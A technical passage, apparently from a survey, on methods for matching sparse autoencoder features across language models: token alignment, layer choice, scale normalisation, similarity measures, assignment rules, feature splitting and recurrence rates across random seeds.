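The word yields two shared windows, ending at characters 8 and 12. The first pairs A's activation on "believ" with B's on "unbeliev", and the second pairs their activations on "able". The last token in each window is the natural choice because these models process text from left to right, so both have processed the same characters by then. A's activation on "un" has no match in B, so the comparison omits it, along with any feature that fires only there. Adding a third model that kept the whole word as one token would leave only the window ending at character 12.

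On English web text, the losses are small. With four tokenizers, Ognev and colleagues found that 93 per cent of windows closed with a single token per model, and the paired positions made up 91 to 93 per cent of each model's tokens. They allow at most 16 tokens per window and abandon the rest of a passage if no match appears by then, which happened in nine of about 11,500 passages. Seven of these failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, which some tokenizers cut in the middle of a character, and the other two involved 17-digit strings. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's tests on 1,000 texts, more than 99 per cent aligned, and most of the failures were chats, often with emoji or curly quotation marks. The losses would probably be larger for an atlas covering many languages. Both versions of the algorithm also skip special tokens, such as those that mark turns in a chat, so features that respond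 only to them are left out of the comparison.

Wu and Che use character offsets instead, which record where each token starts and ends in the original text, and intersect the models' token spans. If researchers keep only the places where every model ends a token, the result for "unbelievable" is the same as before:

$$\{2,8,12\}\cap\{8,12\}=\{8,12\}.$$

The rule for overlaps matters because if researchers keep every overlap between spans, they also pair A's "un" with B's "unbeliev", although A has not yet reached "believ". With offsets, nobody has to convert tokens back into text and compare spellings, so a long string of digits causes no problem. Offsets also make it easier to add models later. Ognev and colleagues store the offsets of their windows so that a new model can be fitted to the existing boundaries.

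Puri and colleagues avoid token alignment by max-pooling. For each sentence, they keep only the largest value that each neuron or feature reaches. Their sentences average 30 tokens, and pooling discards where in the sentence the response occurred. Suppose one feature has strengths (0, 5, 0) on the three words of "She visited Paris" and another has strengths (0, 0, 5). Word by word, their correlation is −0.5. After pooling, both have the value 5, and if verbs of travel and names of cities often appear in the same sentences, the two features will look like the same feature. Pooling may be good enough for features that track the topic of a sentence, but it works poorly for matching features that detect particular words.

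### Which layer to read

Each layer changes the activation, so a feature may be present at one depth and absent at another. Researchers usually pick layers by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Wu and Che read activations at 60 per cent depth, which they chose based on pilot runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken use middle layers, Ognev and colleagues read at about 85 per cent, and some studies use the final layer.

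Matching layers by relative depth is a convention, because models may not spread their processing evenly over their layers. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and Qwen3 1.7B has 28, so half depth is layer 8 in Llama and layer 14 in Qwen. If both needed four layers to assemble tokens into words, Llama would finish at 25 per cent of its depth and Qwen at 14 per cent, so matching by relative depth would pair layers that do different things.

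Some evidence suggests that the convention can miss the best pairing. Puri and colleagues compared layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, at 77 per cent of depth, with five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The closest fit was with layer 19, at 59 per cent, rather than layer 25, at 78 per cent. This is only weak evidence, because they tested just five layers and took Llama's activations from inside its MLP blocks but Gemma's from the residual stream.

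The choice of depth also affects how similar models appear. Ognev and colleagues measured how much of one model's variation they could reproduce from another model's feature strengths. The average was 65 per cent halfway through the models and 60 per cent at 85 per cent of their depth, although the shared dictionary reconstructed each model from its own feature strengths about equally well at both depths. They describe depth as a free parameter that they fixed once and did not tune. Any figure for the proportion of features that two models share therefore applies only to the layers compared.

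A better procedure is to record several layers of each model and compare every pair of layers across the two models. That gives up to 448 pairs for the Llama and Qwen models above, and the best of so many will look good partly by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the pair on one set of texts and report how well it matches on another.

### Keeping one model from dominating

Models also differ in the size of their activations. The typical length of an activation vector varied by three orders of magnitude across the four models that Ognev and colleagues compared. When researchers fit something to several models at once by minimising the sum of their squared errors, the models with the largest activations can dominate the fit.

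Suppose model A's activations have length 1,000 and model B's have length 1. Their squared lengths are 1,000,000 and 1. Reducing A's unexplained share from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent lowers the total error by 100, while reconstructing B perfectly, starting from nothing, lowers it by only 1. The fit will spend nearly all its capacity on A. Wu and Che prevent this by dividing each model's error by that model's own variation:

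$$\mathrm{FVU}(h,\hat h)=\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2+\epsilon}.$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction, $\bar h$ the model's mean activation and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. With this measure, an error of 10 per cent counts equally in every model. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale the activations themselves so that their median length is the same in both models.

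Differences in scale between models can cause trouble even after researchers have balanced the errors. SharedSAE uses the same active features for all four models, and Ognev and colleagues choose them by adding up the models' scores for each feature. When they added the raw scores, Gemma contributed 93 per cent of the total, while Llama and OLMo contributed almost nothing. Rescaling the activations beforehand overcorrected, leaving Gemma with 7 per cent and Llama with 40. Each model contributed a quarter only when they normalised the scores themselves. The training loss was no worse without this step, so the loss alone would not have revealed that one model's scores largely determined the features used for all four.

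A related problem arises inside a single model, where a few coordinates can take enormous values, often on the first token of a text. If one coordinate in a model of width 100 has a variance of 900 and the other 99 have a variance of 1 each, a reconstruction that captures only the large coordinate explains 90 per cent of the variance but misses the other 99 coordinates. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

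Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen up to ten times the median length, so they can count up to a hundred times as much in a squared error. During training, they ignored any activation more than twice the median length. Wu and Che kept such values and found them the hardest to reconstruct. Their shared dictionary left 53 per cent of Qwen's variation unexplained, compared with 32 per cent of Llama's, yet putting the reconstruction back into Qwen changed its predictions only slightly. The poor reconstruction probably comes more from a few extreme coordinates than from missing features.

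Researchers could also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This reduces the extremes but changes the angles between decoder directions, so they would need to undo the scaling before comparing directions by angle.

### Which texts to use

Researchers can't register a feature that their texts never trigger, because it has zero strength on every token and its correlation with any other feature is undefined. An SAE trained on those texts would probably not have learned the feature either. Hyperalignment has a similar limit, since it can align only the brain responses that a film evokes.

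Matching rare features takes a lot of text. A feature that fires on one token in a million will appear about four times in the 4 million positions that Ognev and colleagues used, which is too few for a reliable match, and about 100 times in the 100 million that Jiralerspong and Bricken used.

A small sample can also make shared features look unique. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues counted 1,397 features that only one model used regularly (on at least 0.1 per cent of tokens). When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still qualified. Other models also used 497 of them regularly, and most of the rest fell below the threshold for every model. The total fell only to 1,144 because other features newly qualified.

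The kind of text matters as much as the amount. Jiralerspong and Bricken used equal parts web pages and chats with AI models. They found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material, which web pages alone might never have revealed. Ognev and colleagues used only English educational web pages, then tested their finished dictionary on Wikipedia. The median correlation between models for the same feature was 0.72, against 0.79 on the original corpus, and they conclude that the sharing comes from the models and not from the dictionary's training text. The result is encouraging, but Wikipedia is also English explanatory prose, so the test provides little evidence about conversation, program code or other languages.

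## Matching single features between two dictionaries

Researchers with two dictionaries and a common set of texts can look for each feature's counterpart using a measure of how similar two features are and a rule for choosing partners. The share of features that appear to match depends on the measure, the rule, and whether the researchers dropped any features before counting.

### Comparing directions and comparing responses

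When two SAEs describe the same activations, researchers usually compare decoder directions by their cosine:

$$\cos(d_i,d'_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in one dictionary and $d'_j$ is that of feature $j$ in the other. The value is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It depends only on the SAEs' weights, so computing it doesn't require running text through the model. Researchers can compare the rows of the two encoders in the same way.

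This fails between models, even when the widths are equal. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test on nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds. An SAE from one model reconstructed another model's activations very badly, which the post attributes to an unknown rotation between the two.

Researchers comparing different models therefore look at when the features fire. If $z_{ti}$ is the strength of feature $i$ on token $t$, and $z'_{tj}$ the strength of feature $j$ in the other model at the same place in the text, their correlation is

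$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (z_{ti}-\bar z_i)(z'_{tj}-\bar z'_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_{ti}-\bar z_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z'_{tj}-\bar z'_j)^2}} .$$

Matching features by the correlation between their activations doesn't use the coordinates of either model, so the models can have different widths. But the result depends on the texts sampled. If a feature fires on only one token in the sample, it has a correlation of exactly 1 with any feature that fires only on that token, whatever the two represent.

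The two measures mostly agree where both are available. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that, among feature pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly the features fired. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a similar check on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, in which matching by direction and by response ranked the SAE designs in the same order of consistency. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out that neither measure guarantees that removing one matched feature would have the same effect on the model as removing the other.

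A similarity score also means little without knowing what unrelated features would score. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, but the best match among 32,768 random directions will reach about 0.15. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, also matches two random dictionaries of the same size and reports their mean cosine alongside that of the real dictionaries.

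Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, had no such reference. They compared Pythia-70m, a transformer, which can look back at every earlier token, with Mamba-130m, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state. They scored pairs of features by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They report that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features are "aligned" with one in Pythia. But they took the cut-off for alignment, 0.35, from the range of scores they observed, and the highest score was only 0.41. Two unrelated features that each fired on 55 per cent of tokens would score 0.38 by chance. SAE features usually fire much less often than that, but without the firing rates or a random baseline, the 99.98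 per cent is hard to interpret. Nagaraj and colleagues themselves call for a baseline from random pairs.

### Choosing partners

The simplest rule is best match, which pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B. Several features in A can end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment rules this out by looking for the pairing with the highest total similarity,

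$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between feature $i$ in A and feature $j$ in B, and $\pi$ gives every feature in A a different partner. With $n$ features in each dictionary there are $n!$ possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm, which dates from 1955, finds the best one without trying them all.

The two rules can disagree even with three features in each dictionary:

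| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. With a threshold of 0.7, every feature in A has a counterpart. One-to-one assignment can use B1 only once. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 0.90 + 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.90. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.60 + 0.85 + 0.80 = 2.25, the highest of the six possible totals. The Hungarian algorithm therefore doesn't match A1 with B1, although they are the most similar pair in the table. The similarity between A1 and B2 is below the threshold, so only two of the three features in A have a counterpart.

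The results of best-match search also depend on its direction. When the search starts from B, only two of the three features have a match that meets the threshold, because B2's best match is A1, at 0.60.

Best match may be the better rule for passing labels from B to A, since A1 and A2 can both take the label of B1. But it overcounts the distinct features that the two dictionaries share, because it counts B1 twice. If the dictionaries are the same size, one-to-one assignment pairs every feature, even when the match is poor, so its output is meaningless without a threshold for match quality.

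For two SAEs of the same size on the same model, the choice of matching rule makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matching features under both rules. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used best match because it takes much less computation, then checked it against the Hungarian algorithm. The two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets.

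### Two SAEs on one model

Before obtaining the 30 per cent figure for Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose ran the experiment on a smaller model, Pythia 160M. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of its sixth MLP block. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random initialization differed. They then ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder cosines and once on the encoder cosines. They call a feature shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In this pair, 42 per cent of the features were shared.

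They chose the 0.7 threshold after seeing that the cosines formed a high group and a low group. The average cosine was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder runs agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. With an average of 0.72, many of the agreed pairs must have fallen below 0.7, so a slightly lower threshold would have given a noticeably higher share.

The SAE for Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 features, and 30 per cent of them passed the same test. Both the model and the dictionary were larger than in the Pythia test, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Within Pythia, Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, as did SAEs that kept more features active per token. Longer training increased the overlap. Overlap was fairly steady across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last. An earlier post by their research group,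 EleutherAI, had put the shared portion at about 53 per cent, which suggests how much the figure depends on the set-up.

Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored each description from 0 to 1 by how well it predicted where the feature fires. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner under the other seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. Features with counterparts under more seeds tended to have better descriptions, but a researcher who trains one SAE will probably still miss some interpretable features that another run would have found.

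Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random initialization. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. It could also improve feature matching in other studies that use Gemma Scope.

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds on GPT-2 for ReLU SAEs, the older kind with a penalty on feature strengths, than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, found that 94 per cent of features had a match above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same size. Their test was also easier to pass, since it compared only decoder directions and let several features share a partner.

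Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the instability is avoidable, and they favour TopK. They rely on a theorem that assumes each activation is a weighted sum of $k$ directions from a fixed list. If only one choice of $k$ directions and strengths can produce each activation, and the data cover enough combinations, any two SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly must have the same directions, apart from order and scale. They tested this on artificial data with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions and three directions active at a time. A TopK SAE with exactly 16 features recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

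Real activations don't meet these conditions. Nobody knows how many true directions a language model has, or whether it has a fixed set of them, and SAEs always leave some reconstruction error. So the ranking on artificial data may not hold for real activations, and it didn't hold in Paulo and Belrose's tests on GPT-2.

Song and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations after one-to-one matching. This figure isn't comparable to the 30 per cent, because an average doesn't show how many features have a good counterpart. If 60 per cent of features matched perfectly and the other 40 per cent had only a poor match, with a cosine of 0.5, the average would still be 0.80. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the average best cosine alongside the share of features whose best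 cosine exceeds 0.7 and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's test.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much the strict criterion changes the results. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on small samples of activations and matched each SAE to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. BatchTopK, in the table, is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token.

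| SAE type | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Also both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Agreement between both runs on a feature's partner is weak evidence by itself that the two features match. The runs agreed on one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, but one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with an average cosine above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

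These SAEs probably also started from the same random weights as their reference. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. If so, SAEs trained from different random weights would match less well than those in the table. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary is reproducible.

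### When one feature corresponds to several

Broad features also split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries, and no threshold can solve this problem. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

Splitting can make a feature look absent when it is not. Suppose a feature fires at equal strength on 1,000 tokens out of a million, and a larger dictionary divides those tokens evenly between two features. The original feature's correlation with each half is about √0.5, or 0.71. With three equal parts the correlation drops to 0.58, and with four to 0.5. A researcher using a threshold of 0.7 would find a match if the feature had split in two but not if it had split in three, although the larger dictionary covers the same tokens in both cases.

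Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell whether a feature in the larger of two dictionaries is new or a finer version of something in the smaller one. The method moves features from one SAE into another and measures how the reconstruction changes. They used eight GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features. When they added a feature from the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature one, reconstruction error tended to fall if the feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They call these features novel. Above 0.7, the error tended to rise because the combined SAE represented the same thing twice.

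They swapped the redundant features instead of adding them. They linked every pair of features with a cosine similarity above the threshold to form connected groups, then replaced all the small dictionary's features in each group with all the large dictionary's. They moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the novel features and then swapping the groups, and the error fell on average as they did so.

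Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 (43 per cent) were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.3. The smaller SAE was also noticeably worse at reconstructing activations wherever this feature fired. So a missing match sometimes means that the smaller dictionary lacks the feature.

The right threshold varied between models. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that adding a feature stopped helping at a cosine of about 0.4. A study that applied 0.7 to both models would count many Gemma features as missing from the smaller dictionary when it already covered them. Setting the threshold separately for each pair of dictionaries, using a test like this one, would be safer than adopting 0.7 everywhere.

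Some groups contained a feature in the large dictionary that was close to several in the small one, the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. SAE training rewards using fewer features at once, so it favours the combinations even though they add no information. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Both matches would pass a threshold of 0.7, but one-to-one assignment would have to discard one.

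To find out how common such combinations are, they built a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It approximated each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of each direction is not a sum of simpler parts.

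An atlas therefore needs relations other than "the same feature." A label for "blue" is incomplete for a feature that fires on blue squares, and a label for base64 text is too broad for a feature that fires only on the digits in it. A reference could store groups of related features instead of pairs, and record whether an entry is equal to, part of, or a combination of others. Researchers should at least compare dictionaries of similar size, or some of the differences they find will come from the difference in size.

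### Matching a transformer to Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, made one of the best-controlled comparisons between models, because they measured how much each source of variation lowered the correlation between features. They compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model of similar size that has the same tokenizer and training text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, ran 1 million tokens of web text through the models, and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba.

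They repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia.

| What they compared with Pythia's features | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs on the same model | SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Second Pythia model | SAE and model seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | Seeds and architecture | 0.74 |

When they compared the models' neurons directly, without SAEs, the correlations were close to zero.

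Matching a transformer's features to those of a completely different design lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 more than matching them to another transformer's. Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 also appeared between two sets of SAEs on the same model. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The result also held, with slightly lower correlations, for RWKV, another design that carries a fixed-size state.

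The gap of 0.02 is probably a slight underestimate. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so there were about 590,000 candidates in Mamba, against 295,000 in the second Pythia model, and the best match among more candidates tends to score higher. Searching all layers also let Wang and colleagues test the convention of pairing layers by relative depth. Features in layer $l$ of Pythia matched most often around layer $2l$ of Mamba, as the convention predicts.

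Simple features also match much better than complex ones, which the average doesn't show. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from its strongest examples. Correlations near 1 came mostly from features for single tokens, such as a suffix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two models' features responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Below about 0.2, most features had no recognisable meaning. The best matches are the least informative about whether models form the same concepts, because any model with the same tokenizer has to handle the same tokens.

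Wang and colleagues' two models had an unusual amount in common. Ognev and colleagues found a median best correlation of about 0.45 for models with different developers, training texts and tokenizers. Wang and colleagues' higher figure is a mean rather than a median, but the contrast suggests that shared text and tokens account for part of it.

### Scoring only the features that pass a filter

Wang and colleagues' average includes both good and bad matches. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, first selected the pairs that looked sound, then tested whether the features in them are arranged the same way in both models. For example, the features for "joy" and "grief" might each point in a different direction in one model than in the other, but lie equally far apart in both.

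They compared models of different sizes and generations within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, and the models in each comparison shared a tokenizer. For each feature in one model, they found the feature in the other with the highest correlation. They dropped a pair if either feature's top five tokens included punctuation, a space, a line break or padding, or if the two features had no top token in common. Finally, they removed pairs in which several features had the same partner.

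For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 8,170 of 32,768 features remained after the filters on top tokens, and 4,796 (about 15 per cent) remained after the last step. Typically, 20 per cent of features remained in the main comparisons. For Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, 7 per cent remained.

Lan and colleagues scored how similarly the remaining decoder directions are arranged in the two models, using two methods. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, then looks for combinations of those dimensions that rise and fall together across the paired features. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features in one model and checks whether their counterparts in the other are also relatively near or far apart. Rotating a model's coordinates changes neither score. As a baseline,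 Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs at random.

| Models and layers | SVCCA | RSA | SVCCA, random pairs | RSA, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11, and Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 0.70 | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |

Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer was not significantly similar to any layer it was compared with. The Llama pair reached an SVCCA score of 0.3. Groups of features on one theme also scored well. In the two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. In the two small Gemma models, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant.

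The random baseline shows that two arbitrary sets of directions would not score this well. But it is easy to beat, because the pairing only has to carry some information. The much lower RSA scores suggest that distances between individual features agree only loosely, even where the main dimensions line up.

The filters also raised the scores. In a test with two SAEs trained from different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories, SVCCA rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when Lan and colleagues dropped the features for full stops and padding. Dropping features for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. They argue that punctuation features make bad pairs because a full stop can carry information about whatever came before it, such as a name in one model and food in the other. That is plausible, but keeping a filter because it improves the result makes the match look better than it would on all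 the features.

The quality of the SAEs also had a large effect. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on Pythia-70m with different seeds, using only 100 million tokens. In comparisons involving these SAEs, only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs passed the filters, and the average SVCCA score between matching layers was 0.376, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. When they trained SAEs on a language model with randomised weights, the scores against the real model were very low and about 1 per cent of pairs passed. The similarity therefore seems to depend on what the models have learned and not only on patterns in the text.

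The small text samples are also a concern. The main comparisons used between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens to match dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features. Many features would have fired only a few times, if at all, so chance could produce a high correlation. However, Lan and colleagues got similar scores when they repeated the Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens.

About four-fifths of the features were removed before scoring, so the study shows only that the features which pair up cleanly are arranged in partly similar ways, not that the models learn the same features. Lan and colleagues say much the same, and leave open whether the rest are missing from the other model or the SAEs failed to capture them. The share of features with a counterpart may be higher than the 20 per cent that survived, because the filters remove punctuation features whether or not they match, and those were among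 the best-matched features in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

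## Recording how often each feature recurs

A feature that has a match in one other dictionary may have none in a third. A probabilistic atlas needs to state how likely each feature is to recur, so its makers must compare each feature with many dictionaries and count how many contain a match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues do this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using SAEs that differ only in their random seed.

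They choose one SAE as the anchor and compare its features with those of $N$ others. For anchor feature $i$ they compute

$$X_i=\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i,d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\},\qquad \hat p_i=\frac{X_i}{N}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $d_j^{(s)}$ is direction $j$ in dictionary $s$. Each dictionary adds 1 to $X_i$ if any of its directions has a cosine of at least 0.7 with $d_i$. The recurrence rate $\hat p_i$ estimates $p_i$, the probability that an SAE trained from a new seed would contain the feature.

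### Ninety-six dictionaries from one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using 1 billion tokens of web text for each. Each SAE has 16,384 features and keeps 64 active per token. An anchor feature can therefore recur in up to 95 other SAEs.

The mean recurrence rate was about 0.75, but the features didn't cluster around it. Many recurred in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. The researchers call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By one of their counts, 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. By another, for the same layer and dictionary size, the figures were 45 and 8 per cent. By both counts, more than a third of the features fall between the two cut-offs, so an atlas can't simply sort features into stable and unstable.

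These rates are probably too high, because all 96 SAEs saw the same activations in the same order. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), two SAEs started from identical weights but saw their data in different orders, and only 30 per cent of their features matched by the end of training. Rates measured by varying both the order and the starting weights would better predict what another laboratory would find.

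### How many dictionaries a rate needs

A feature that recurs in 10 dictionaries out of 10 has a recurrence rate of 1, but its true probability could easily be lower. The Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion, runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. When every comparison is a match, the lower end simplifies to $N/(N+3.84)$.

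| Matches | Recurrence rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 to 1.00 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 73 of 73 | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| 91 of 95 | 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 48 of 95 | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.60 |

To be confident that a feature's true rate is at least 0.95, a researcher needs to find it in all of about 73 dictionaries. If one dictionary lacks a match, the researcher needs 109 matches in 110. Even with 95 comparisons, a feature that barely qualifies as stable could have a true rate of 0.90.

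The interval is based on one feature's matches alone. In a layer where about half the features recur almost every time, a feature with 10 matches out of 10 probably has a true rate well above 0.72. But a researcher starting on a new model doesn't know how common these stable features are. Their share of a whole dictionary is easier to estimate than any one feature's rate, because errors on thousands of features partly cancel, as they do in the group maps of the MIDB atlas.

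Few groups will train 73 SAEs for every layer. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict recurrence from a single SAE. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m and labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both of the others, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then fitted a classifier to six statistics computed from one SAE, such as how often a feature fires and how strongly.

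The classifier ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for firing frequency alone. The best single statistic, at 82 per cent, was a measure called neighbour crowding, which is the average cosine between a feature's direction and the ten nearest directions in its own dictionary. Features in more crowded regions recurred more often.

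The same classifier worked nearly as well on Pythia-410m as one fitted to that model's own labels (82 against 83 per cent). On GPT-2 it scored 77 per cent after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model, but 41 per cent, worse than guessing, without the rescaling. Such a classifier could give new features a provisional rating, though the test was easier than real use would be because it left out features that matched in only one of the two other dictionaries. The labels are also imprecise, since a feature with a true recurrence rate of 0.7 would be labelled "stable" about half the time.

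### What recurring features respond to

Stable features in the GPT-2 study fire more often than unstable ones, on 0.44 per cent of tokens compared with 0.18 per cent. When Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features, the unstable ones tended to get descriptions about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran". Typical stable features responded to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, to reflexive pronouns, or to "no longer" and related negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. In a test of 100 features, GPT-5 used the descriptions alone to distinguish stable features from unstable ones with 88 per cent accuracy.

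Many stable features in GPT-2 respond to a single word, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that features for single tokens match best between models. Unstable features more often respond to a fragment shared by many unrelated words, and there are many ways to divide words by their spelling.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by setting features from each group to zero and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the difference in how much the two groups fire. Removing the unstable features hardly changed explained variance, but removing the stable ones lowered it substantially. They found the same pattern in GPT-2's next-token predictions when they put the damaged reconstructions back into the model.

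An atlas that left out the unstable features would therefore lose little of the average activation. But these are averages over ordinary web text, and a feature that fires on one token in 500 has little effect on them, though it could matter a great deal to someone investigating a rare behaviour.

Measuring recurrence also helps detect features that have accurate descriptions but reflect nothing the model learned. The same researchers trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the resulting features still had descriptions that predicted their activity well, but a much smaller share were stable than in the trained model.

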